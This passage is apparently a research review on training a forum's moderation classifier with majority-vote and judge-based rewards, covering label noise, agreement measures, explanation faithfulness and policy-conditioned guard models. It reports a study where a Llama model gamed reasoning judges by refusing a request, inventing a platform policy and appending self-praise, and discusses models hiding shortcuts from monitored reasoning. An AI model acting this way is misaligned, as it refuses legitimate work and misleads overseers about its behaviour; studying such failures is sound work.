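Rewarding agreement means sampling several answers to the same input, treating the most common one as correct, and giving a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. Suppose the leaflet post is a violation, but the model labels it "allowed" in five of eight answers and "violation" in three. Training then reinforces the five wrong answers and discourages the three correct ones, just as it would if a reviewer had mistakenly marked the post "allowed".

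The next eight rollouts might favour "violation", so the average over many groups matters more than any single group. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out this average for groups of three, the simplest case. If p is the probability that the model answers "allowed", there are three possibilities:

- All three rollouts match. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing.
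- "Allowed" wins two to one, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The update raises the log-odds of "allowed", which are log(p / (1 − p)), by some amount c.
- "Violation" wins two to one, with probability 3p(1 − p)². The update lowers the log-odds of "allowed" by the same amount.

The average effect is therefore

> change in log-odds = 3c × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when p is above 50% and negative when p is below it, so on average the model moves towards whichever label it already prefers. This happens whether or not that label is correct, because the formula doesn't include the correct label. If p is 60%, "allowed" wins two to one in 43% of groups and loses two to one in 29%. The effect is strongest when p is about 79% and fades as p approaches 100%, because almost every group is then unanimous.

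*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any number of possible answers. If the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%. In the paper's formula, a full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a model that starts at 60% "allowed" would move to 80%, 92% and 97% in three full steps. A real update covers only part of a full step.

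The majority answer can change during training if two answers start with similar probabilities. When p is 60%, "violation" still wins 35% of three-rollout majority votes, so a few lucky votes early in training can put it ahead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. In one simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won in 30% of runs. They also trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as locked in when its probability reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 locked-in questions, and none of the answers changed. Chance can therefore lead the model to the right label on a borderline post, but it can equally lead it to mislabel one it would have got right. Disagreement filtering, which selects posts with mixed labels, would select many of these borderline posts.

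### Early gains and later collapse

Training on majority votes can still improve a model at first, because voting helps on posts that the model usually gets right. If the model labels a post correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 15 rollouts is correct 79% of the time, and training on the vote moves the accuracy of single answers towards 79%.

He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, and sometimes better, on three sets of competition problems. With more training, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Changing the batch size, the number of rollouts and other settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority vote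 also peaked early and then dropped sharply, especially on harder questions.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on problems from a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B solved 7.5% of them before training, 22.1% after training on majority votes and 62.7% after training on the true answers. They trained and tested on the same problems, so the last figure partly reflects the model learning those particular answers. Under majority voting, the rollouts quickly became almost unanimous, and accuracy then stopped improving.

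*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme failure. A Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In one published example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. In another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and then answered 0. Both rollouts received full reward because the others in their groups also ended in 0 and the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

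Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned that a model could earn this reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Different questions start with different majority answers, so reinforcing those answers does not explain such a collapse. Ding attributes it to the parameters that the questions share. Every question in the training set reinforces a tendency that affects all questions, such as a preference for one number. A preference specific to one question gets only that question's share of the training, so with more questions it takes longer to settle, and the common tendency has more time to grow.

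This would explain why He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more. Ding also trained a small model with and without a shared direction in its parameters, and it collapsed only with the shared direction. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. It ranked them by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

A policy classifier may be especially prone to this problem because every post has the same two possible labels. If most of the forum's posts are harmless and the classifier usually allows them, Ding's equations imply that training pushes it towards "allowed" on average from the first step. That push could carry over to the few violations until the classifier allows everything. This is an inference from a simplified model, and none of these experiments tested it on forum posts.

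### Why wrong votes can still be useful

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time exaggerates the damage from wrong votes, because a training step combines the updates from hundreds of questions. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so the rest of the batch could outweigh a wrong vote.

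Even many wrong votes matter little in a large batch if they push the model in unrelated directions while the correct votes partly push it in a common direction. With four times as many questions, the combined effect of the errors roughly doubles, but the common part of the correct signal becomes four times as large. If the errors also push in a common direction, a larger batch doesn't remove their effect.

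Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from the true answers on mathematics problems, using the same rollouts. After they corrected for sampling noise, the similarity between the two update directions was about 1 for all five models, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. The errors from wrong votes were no more similar to one another than the effects of random rewards were.

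They then trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps of 256 problems each. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training on votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so training on other problems must have helped. On the full test set, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on the true answers raised it to 84.5%.

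He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong, yet the model improved on two other sets of problems. On the 32 training problems, the majority answer was wrong every time after step 100. Both findings fit the formula for a single post, because training can entrench errors on some problems while improving answers to others.

These studies seem to conflict partly because they ran for different lengths of time. Wilson and colleagues stopped at 20 steps, while Rahman and colleagues saw the collapse after 500. Within nine steps, errors from wrong votes were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The benefit also depended on taking votes from the current model. Votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate but much less useful.

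Whether majority voting helps also depends on the starting model. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only a Qwen model specialized in mathematics kept improving under majority voting without additional fine-tuning. A Llama model improved after supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, but not after the same fine-tuning without the reasoning.

A policy classifier's errors are more likely to follow the same pattern than errors in mathematics. Two unrelated mathematics problems usually have different wrong answers. But if the model has learned to treat any mention of a leaflet as covered by Rule 2, it will make the same mistake on every such post, and a vote will confirm it each time.

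### A test on memes

One of these studies, by Kmainasi and colleagues, did test the idea on moderation. They took meme classifiers already trained on human labels and continued training them on unlabelled memes, using majority answers as the labels. Macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612 on Arabic propaganda memes but fell by one point on English hateful memes. They suggest that the unlabelled English memes, which came from several other datasets, differed too much from the test set.

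Both changes are small. Two of the Arabic test set's four classes contain fewer than 60 memes each, and a six-point change in either class's F1 would move the average by 1.5 points. The experiment tests whether majority votes can add to human labels, not whether they can replace them.

### Copying a mistake that reviewers share

Agreement with people can go wrong without any change to the reward formula. Suppose the health forum's policy states that obvious jokes do not count as recommendations. A member writes:

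> Can't sleep? Take one tablet per sheep. Stop when you run out of sheep.

The correct label is "allowed", but the forum's reviewers overlook the sentence about jokes and label all satire "violation". Satire makes up 50 of the 1,000 posts in the test set, and the reviewers label the other 950 correctly.

| Classifier | Agreement with reviewers | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers, including their mistake | 100% | 95% |
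| Labels every post correctly | 95% | 100% |

The test ranks the worse classifier first, and rewarding the model for matching the reviewers trains it to become that classifier. Each rollout that correctly allows a satirical post receives a reward of 0 because it disagrees with the reviewers' label. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

Now suppose the reviewers handle satire properly but mislabel 5% of posts at random. The correct classifier still scores 95%, and no general rule can do better, because nothing about a post predicts whether its label is wrong. When a label is wrong, the reward goes to the wrong answer, and the update is the exact opposite of the correct one. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the average update is therefore (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the correct update. With 5% of labels wrong, the average update is still in the right direction,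 at 90% of its normal size.

Wilson and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by reversing some of the rewards in their mathematics experiment. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random, and in the other, they reversed the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the direction of each resulting update matched that of the correct update.

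| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When about 30% of the rewards were reversed based on answer length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Reversing the same number at random left the direction intact. A mistake about satire may do less damage than the length rule because it affects only one kind of post, while the length rule affected answers to every problem.

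Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%. A forum should not expect its classifier to tolerate that many errors, because with two labels the factor 1 − 2e reaches zero when half the labels are wrong, and at 70%, training pushes the model towards the wrong label.

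### Agreement by chance

If only 5% of posts violate the policy, a classifier that labels every post "allowed" agrees with correct expert labels on 95% of posts but detects none of the violations.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

> κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected agreement is the product of the two raters' rates for each label, summed over the labels. The classifier allows 100% of posts and the experts allow 95%, so the expected agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so κ is 0.

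One classifier flags 60 of 1,000 posts and finds 40 of the 50 violations. It agrees with the experts on 970 posts, only two percentage points more than a classifier that allows everything. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896, so its Cohen's κ is (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71.

Kappa doesn't reveal mistakes that the experts share. Suppose the 1,000 posts in the satire example include 50 real violations, so the reviewers flag 100 posts in total. The classifier that copies the reviewers has a κ of 1, while the correct classifier has a κ of 0.64. Correcting for chance widens the gap between their scores, and the wrong classifier still scores higher.

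Other corrections treat rare labels differently. *Gwet's AC1* estimates chance agreement from the average rate at which the two raters use each label, and the classifier that allows everything scores 0.95 on it. A forum that reports a single agreement figure should therefore name the measure and report recall beside it.

To check propaganda labels written by language models, Kmainasi and colleagues compared them with the combined labels of two people who had independently labelled about 150 memes. Agreement between the combined human labels and the models' labels, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.77. The study also reports close agreement among human annotators, but they were rating the quality of explanations. Neither result measures how often two trained moderators choose the same label under the same policy, which a forum would need to know before treating one moderator's label as correct.

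### When experts help define the correct label

Reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish *prescriptive* annotation, which asks everyone to apply one reading of the rules, from *descriptive* annotation, which records annotators' differing views. The forum would use prescriptive annotation to decide whether a post breaks Rule 1, and descriptive annotation to learn whether members find it irresponsible. Training a policy classifier on descriptive labels would reward it for predicting opinions about the post, even when the policy is clear.

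Policies do not always give a clear answer, though. Suppose a member writes, "The leaflet says one tablet at night, and that worked for me." Rule 2 doesn't specify whether a personal endorsement goes beyond repeating the leaflet's dose. If the forum's policy team decides that it does, there may be no prior right answer for that decision to contradict. On such posts, being correct partly means matching the experts. Liu and colleagues describe a process at Meta that reflects this, in which the policy makers' first few hundred labels define the standard.

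The reply also applies to satire. If the policy did not mention jokes and the policy team had decided that they count as recommendations, the classifier that flags all satire would be the correct one. But in the example, the policy excludes jokes and the reviewers overlooked the exclusion, so they agree only because they all made the same mistake. Expert judgement can fill a gap in the policy, but it can't make a label correct when the policy's text clearly implies the opposite.

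It also matters whether consistent labels come from a policy team's decision or from a habit that reviewers picked up from one another. A policy team can state its reading, apply it to similar posts and add it to the policy. A habit may look just as consistent in the data, although nobody decided on it. The forum can distinguish the two by asking the policy team to label the disputed posts and give its reasons.

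### Improving the expert labels

Labelling each post several times works well against random error. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of posts, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Adjudication achieves the same result with fewer labels. Two reviewers label every post, and a third decides only when they disagree, which happens on 18% of posts. Even if the third reviewer is no better than the others, the final error rate is 2.8%, and each post needs an average of 2.18 labels instead of 3. Neither method helps with satire if every reviewer makes the same mistake.

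There is less evidence on how much adjudication improves a trained classifier. Kmainasi and colleagues had two language models label the propaganda techniques in each Arabic meme, and a third model combined their answers and resolved disagreements. Adding the resulting labels and explanations to supervised fine-tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51. The baseline was trained without any of this extra information, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of resolving disagreements.

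Trainers could also keep the split between reviewers instead of reducing it to one label. If three of five reviewers choose "violation", that answer could earn 0.6 and "allowed" could earn 0.4. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the difference in size, so a three-to-two split trains the model as strongly as a unanimous label. Without the division, the update for the split is a fifth as large as for a unanimous label.

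Another option is to give no reward when the right label is uncertain. *JURY-RL* (2026) addresses a similar problem in mathematics, where the model proposes an answer by majority vote and a formal proof checker tries to verify it. If the check is inconclusive, giving every rollout zero teaches the model nothing, so the method penalizes the majority answer and encourages some of the others. This would be risky in moderation. With only two labels, penalizing "allowed" means encouraging "violation", even though nobody has shown that the post breaks a rule. Giving every rollout zero is safer, and the forum can send the post to its policy team.

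Clearer rules can prevent some of the uncertainty. CoPE's developers revised their policies until independent labels agreed closely, and the forum could add a sentence to Rule 2 about personal endorsements. OpenAI's customer guide advises developers to check that experts agree before starting reinforcement fine-tuning. The forum can check this by having several reviewers separately label the same posts under the same policy. If they often disagree, the forum should clarify the rules or train the reviewers before it pays to train the model.

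The reviewers who mislabel all satire would pass this check with perfect agreement. To catch their error, the policy writers need to label some posts without seeing the reviewers' labels. A random sample of 100 posts would contain only about five satirical ones, so the policy writers should also draw separate samples of satire, quotations and other kinds of post that reviewers might misread in the same way.

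## Does a highly scored explanation show why the label was given?

A judge model can give an explanation full marks even when the label had a different cause. So even a forum with reliable expert labels has to decide how far to trust its classifier's explanations. Members who appeal against a removal will read them, and moderators may rely on them to find out what the classifier has learned.

### Persuasive, supportive, grounded or faithful

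Suppose the forum's classifier labels the leaflet post "violation" because it has learned to flag any post where "take" comes before a number. It has never learned to compare a post with Rule 2. Each explanation below has the property named beside it but is flawed in another way.

| Property | Explanation of "violation" | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | "Careful review against both rules leaves no doubt about this post." | It cites no evidence |
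| Supports the label | "The writer recommends five tablets, which breaks Rule 1." | The writer recommends two |
| Grounded | "The writer names the leaflet and repeats its dose of one tablet." | It is true but gives no reason to remove the post |
| Faithful | "The word 'take' comes before a number." | The policy has no such rule |

A different explanation would score higher on a rubric: "The writer recommends two tablets, which breaks Rule 1, and Rule 2 protects only posts that repeat the leaflet's dose." This explanation is persuasive, grounded and supports the label. But it is unfaithful for this classifier, because neither rule affected the label. The forum may not discover the real cause until the classifier removes a post that says "Take two minutes to read the leaflet."

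A judge given the post, the policy and the explanation can assess every property in the table except faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the classifier's behaviour, so testing it requires experiments on the classifier.

### What Meta measured during training

Liu and colleagues at Meta use "faithfulness" differently, to mean following instructions without inventing or misreading them. They use "factuality" to mean sticking to the facts given in the policy, which is close to groundedness. Neither measure tests what led the model to its label.

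The factual error rate fell mostly because the explanations got shorter. For example, if each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of explanations with ten claims contain an error, compared with about 10% of those with two. The error rate per explanation falls by three-quarters, although the claims are no more reliable. Counting errors per claim would avoid this problem.

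Models trained with reinforcement alone became worse at following instructions, and some of their output was unstructured or off topic. Models that first had supervised fine-tuning kept their reasoning structured but made more factual errors. They wrote plausible, well-formed rationales that fitted the expected label but sometimes misrepresented the policy.

Rewarding the model for correct labels can produce well-written rationales that misquote a rule, because the reward reinforces the misquotation whenever the label is correct. The rationales still read well because supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model what a good explanation looks like.

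Liu and colleagues call these rationales post hoc, meaning that the model writes them to justify a label instead of using them to reach it. Their factuality scores are evidence of unsupported claims, but can't show whether the model used a rationale to reach its label. They also credit their combined rewards with improving faithfulness, but the table comparing those rewards gives only precision, recall and F1, which don't measure faithfulness even in the paper's own sense of the word.

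### Explanations that fit the label but not the picture

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between whether an explanation supports a label and whether it is grounded. They trained models to decide whether an image would persuade people to follow a message such as "Make coffee at home". Untrained models often took the shortcut of calling an image persuasive if it showed a coffee machine, even when human raters had not found it persuasive.

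The researchers gave larger teacher models the image, the message and the correct label, and asked them for rationales from several perspectives. In some prompts they asked for evidence on both sides, and in others they asked about the whole scene or small details. They then trained smaller models on these rationales with supervised fine-tuning.

In samples from the four sets of teacher rationales, 98.1% to 100% supported the label, but only 79.9% to 85.6% were grounded in the image. A teacher that already has the label can easily produce a rationale that supports it. Describing the image accurately is harder, and a false detail can make the rationale look stronger.

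The judges also differed in reliability. Measured against human annotators, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 99.6% when judging whether a rationale supported the label. GPT-6 Astra, which judged groundedness, had a balanced accuracy of 80.1% and a Cohen's κ of 0.42. In a further check of 300 rationales, 79% of GPT-6 Astra's disagreements with people involved rationales that it rejected and they accepted. The teachers' rationales may therefore be better grounded than the figures suggest.

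The smaller models' rationales also became better grounded, with the share rising from 61.5% without training to 79.3% after training on the teachers' rationales, averaged over four models. Yet training on labels alone produced similar accuracy, so a classifier can become much better at describing evidence without becoming much better at choosing the label. For one model, accuracy was 74.6% with labels alone and 75.1% with rationales.

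### Pointing to the evidence

A safety classifier can quote the words that justify its label, which makes its explanation easier to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are safety classifiers for AI systems' inputs and outputs. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts and 5,000 sets that each contain a prompt, an AI model's reasoning and its final response. Three large models each labelled every part and quoted the evidence for their labels. The researchers kept a quotation only if the model that supplied it had given the majority label and the quotation appeared word for word in the source. If no quotation met both conditions, people annotated the text.

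Only four of the 18 guard models explain their labels: Octopus, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard. Their F1 for the labels ranged from 77% to 88%, but their score for identifying evidence was only 9.5% to 14.9%. That score measures shared words:

> TokenF1 = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in the model's evidence + words in the reference evidence)

If the reference evidence for the leaflet post is "Take two", the explanation "The writer recommends two tablets, which breaks Rule 1" has nine words and shares one with the reference. It identifies the right evidence but scores only 2 × 1 ÷ (9 + 2), or 18%, which is still higher than every average in the study. If the researchers scored whole explanations this way, as their description seems to imply, the averages are low partly because explaining evidence takes more and different words than quoting it. Safe content is also hard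 to score this way, because it is often safe due to what it leaves out, and no phrase in it can show that.

The poor results are not all due to the measure. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined, Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the response as unsafe, but its explanations missed the unsafe passages.

Training a model to quote evidence gives much better results on a similar measure. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built ARBITER, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. It writes a short case for calling a prompt safe and another for calling it unsafe, compares them, and gives a label. For an unsafe prompt, it also lists the words or phrases responsible. The researchers trained it by supervised fine-tuning, with human-readable evidence annotations as targets. Versions tested on the same kind of data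 they were trained on matched the annotated phrases with an F1 of 67% to 78%. The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison with *TRACE*, but a forum that wants quotable evidence should probably train its classifier to provide it.

### Deleting and changing the evidence

Matching an annotator's phrases shows that a classifier can find the evidence, but its label might still depend on something else. To test whether the explanation is faithful, researchers remove or alter the cited evidence and run the classifier again. If the label depended on that evidence, the classifier should become less confident in its original label.

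Islam and colleagues did this with prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. They deleted the first cited phrase, the first two, the first three, and then all of them, and measured how far the probability of "unsafe" fell each time:

> comprehensiveness = average of (probability before deletion − probability after deletion)

If deleting "Take two" lowers the probability for the leaflet post from 95% to 20%, the drop is 75 percentage points. Averaging this drop over the four kinds of deletion gives the *area over the perturbation curve*. The researchers conclude that ARBITER relies on the phrases it cites. They tested only correctly flagged prompts, so the result doesn't cover explanations for missed violations or false alarms.

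Deletion has a further weakness. Removing the offending words usually makes the content harmless, so any accurate classifier will lower its estimate, whatever its reason. Rewording the evidence can separate a classifier that applies the rules from one that flags "take" before a number:

| Change to the leaflet post | Label under the policy | Label from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Take two." | Allowed | Allowed |
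| Replace it with "Two is the right dose." | Violation | Allowed |
| Replace it with "Take two minutes to read it." | Allowed | Violation |

Both classifiers pass the deletion test. Only the rewordings show that an explanation based on Rules 1 and 2 is unfaithful for the classifier with the shortcut.

A faithful explanation can also fail a deletion test. If a post recommends two tablets in two separate sentences and the explanation quotes one of them, deleting that sentence still leaves enough evidence in the other for the same label. Testers therefore need to check what evidence remains after each edit.

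ARBITER also shows that one part of an explanation may be more reliable than another. Two annotators read 200 of its answers and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. The deliberation agreed with the correct label in about 80%, but the final labels would be right in about 86% of such a sample, based on the error rates on the full test set. The model therefore seems to reach some correct labels despite its deliberation. Some mismatches may come from deliberations that chose neither side, since its training examples allowed only 40 tokens for this step.

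For images, Lee and colleagues tested each rationale by altering the evidence it cited instead of deleting words. GPT-5 turned the rationale into an editing instruction, an image model used it to weaken the cited evidence, and the classifier classified the edited image. The rationale passed if the probability of the original label fell at all. Human annotators judged that about 75% of the edits had shifted the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction.

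The untrained models did best on this test, although their rationales were the least grounded and supported their labels least often. Training on the teachers' rationales improved both properties but lowered sensitivity to the cited evidence, especially in one of the four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the teachers taught the smaller models to mention many details, including some that hardly affect the decision. A judge that rewards thorough descriptions could have the same effect on a policy classifier. The researchers also caution that their tests cannot establish which reasoning a model actually used.

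A tester can also add something that should make no difference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to choose between two summaries and explain the choice. They kept the summaries the same but changed the labels attached to them. Some labels correctly named the kind of system that wrote each summary, some were swapped, and some were impressive but meaningless badges. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels.

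The forum could attach a "pharmacist" badge to the leaflet post. If the label then changes to "allowed" and the explanation discusses only Rule 2, the explanation has left out the badge, which caused the change. Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores the summaries from those notes alone and cannot edit them. This made the judgements much less sensitive to the labels.

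### When the judge becomes the target

The judges in those experiments made mistakes without anyone trying to fool them. Reinforcement pushes the model towards exploiting such mistakes, because it makes any text that the judge wrongly scores highly more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that training also moves a model's answers away from those the judge learned to score, so the judge has to extrapolate.

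Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this pressure in a controlled setting. This was a separate group, at Meta and Yale, and its task was general instruction following, not moderation. The experiment had three stages:

1. **A reference judge.** OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as correct.
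2. **Smaller judges.** Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores from about 164,000 examples. Some gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, after learning from the reference judge's own reasoning.
3. **Models trained against the smaller judges.** Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters learned to write answers that earned high scores, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

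Training against the non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. The models eventually earned almost full marks from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, and the reference judge's scores began to climb quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the reasoning judges had only appeared to solve the problem. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay about personal habits, it refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, marked the end of its response and then added a note praising the refusal. It used the same strategy in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target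 this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The other two models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the success depended partly on the starting model.

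A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether training against it would lead to reward hacking. With rubrics written by the reference judge, a judge that did not reason reached an agreement of 0.897 with the reference scores, where 1 is perfect. The larger reasoning judge reached 0.893. Training against the judge with rubrics still led to reward hacking. A forum therefore cannot approve a rubric judge just because it agrees with moderators on a set of existing explanations.

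Policy labelling offers some protection that this experiment lacked. A classifier that abandons the task loses the reward for correct labels, and a judge can check claims against a short post and a written policy. But a classifier could still give the right label, invent a rule that fits it and add that its explanation is accurate. To catch this, the forum should have people read a sample of the highest-scoring explanations throughout training, because the same text may also mislead a second model.

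### Should anyone score the reasoning?

Rubric rewards can improve reasoning on the criteria a judge measures, and in Meta's experiments the labels improved too. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes a different approach at OpenAI, which keeps automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. OpenAI had also put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

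The disagreement is about whether a model penalized for bad reasoning stops using it or only stops writing it down. Suppose four rollouts for the leaflet post all end in "violation" because of the shortcut. Two mention that "take" comes before a number, and two give the polished explanation based on Rules 1 and 2. With a label reward alone, all four get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a rubric scores the polished explanations higher, those two rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the two that mention the shortcut get −1. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut, but it still uses it.

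Leaving the reasoning unscored also causes problems. In Meta's experiments, unscored reasoning shrank until there was little left to monitor. The gpt-oss-safeguard models' reasoning contains invented rules, which make it unsuitable as an explanation for members. Rewarding the label also influences the reasoning before it, so leaving the reasoning ungraded does not make it faithful.

The case for leaving the reasoning unscored is weaker for a policy classifier than for an AI agent that can take many kinds of action. The classifier produces one label, and the forum can test it with thousands of edited posts. If those tests reveal the shortcut, the forum does not need to find it in the classifier's reasoning. But testers can only check for shortcuts they have thought of, and reasoning that shows how the classifier chose the label may reveal others.

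### Scoring a separate rationale

The forum could let the classifier reason freely and then write a label and a short rationale for members. It would show a judge the post, the policy, the label and the rationale, but not the reasoning. The forum could then reward a clear, grounded rationale without directly penalizing candid reasoning.

With ordinary GRPO, a high score for a polished rationale would also reinforce the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning was hidden from the judge. To prevent this, the trainer would have to calculate a separate advantage for the rationale and apply it only to the rationale's tokens.

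Pressure on the rationale could still affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Lee and colleagues' image study offers indirect evidence. In one version of GRPO, they updated the model using only the tokens of its final answer, yet the share of grounded rationales rose from 61.5% to 67.6%. That change was an improvement, but pressure to write polished rationales could also make the reasoning less faithful to how the model chose the label. Using one model to label and another to write the rationale would prevent this, although the second model would then be explaining a decision it did not make.

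Meta's rubric scored the whole output, so the results do not show whether a separate rationale would raise F1 as much. A rationale written after the label cannot have helped to choose that label, so training on it could improve the labels only indirectly, through the shared parameters.

Scoring the rationale separately would not make it faithful either. Lee and colleagues propose training objectives that reward sensitivity to the cited evidence. The forum could require the classifier to quote a phrase in its rationale, then remove that phrase from the post and add a bonus if the label becomes less probable. The classifier could exploit this by quoting the entire post, since deleting everything removes any violation. Limiting the quotation's length would help, but the classifier with the "take" shortcut could still earn the bonus by quoting "Take two". The forum would need to include rewordings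 such as "Two is the right dose" when computing the reward, and hold out others to test the result.

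## Does the trained classifier apply the policy it is given?

A classifier can label the leaflet post "violation" without using the forum's policy, because it may already have learned that telling strangers to double a dose is dangerous. Its explanation can still cite Rule 1. The forum might not notice this until it changes the rule and the labels stay the same.

### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

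Most content in safety tests is harmful under any common policy, so a model can do well from general knowledge. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 language models to label prompts under a written safety policy, then repeated the test without the policy. Average accuracy differed by no more than 0.02. The researchers say this is because their policy broadly matches the ones AI companies already use in training.

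Classifiers do much worse on unfamiliar rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynaBench, a test of 543 dialogues with rules that a business might write for its chatbot, such as transferring a customer who has said "representative" four times. GuardReasoner-8B, a safety classifier that reasons before it answers, had an average F1 of 81.5% on six ordinary safety benchmarks but only 22.0% on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 scored 72.1% and 13.1%.

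A better test keeps the content fixed, changes the policy, and checks both that the label survives a rewording and that it changes when the new meaning requires it. The leaflet post shows why both parts are necessary:

| Change to the policy | Correct label | Classifier that ignores the policy | Classifier that allows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put Rule 2 before Rule 1 | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
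| Replace "recommends" with "advises taking" | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| Delete Rule 1 | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |

Deleting Rule 1 exposes the classifier that ignores the policy, but the one that allows everything passes that test by accident.

### Deleting and shuffling rules

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran both kinds of test on existing models before proposing their own classifier. They compared Qwen3-4B, the same model in thinking mode, and DynaGuard-8B, the policy-conditioned classifier that Hoover and colleagues trained.

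For the deletion test, the researchers took content that broke a policy and removed only the broken rules from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". For the shuffling test, on a different benchmark, they changed the order of the rules, which should not affect any label.

| Result | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, thinking | DynaGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that changed to "safe" after deletion | 64% | 82% | 36% |
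| Accuracy with the original order | 75.6% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy with shuffled rules | 72.8% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Consistency of labels across orders | 79.6% | 89.1% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B often kept flagging content after the researchers removed the rule against it. But when they removed the whole policy, all three models labelled almost everything "safe". This may be because any list of rules prompts DynaGuard to flag bad behaviour, sometimes even when no rule on the list prohibits it.

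Shuffling cut DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because the accuracy of the smaller DynaGuard-4B typically varied by only about one point between repeated runs. But compared with Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off, DynaGuard-8B kept its labels more consistently and was still slightly more accurate after the shuffle.

### Did specialised training erode policy reading?

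Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that fine-tuning on policies has "eroded" an ability that ordinary instruction-following models retain. If so, a forum that trains its classifier to apply policies could make it worse at reading them.

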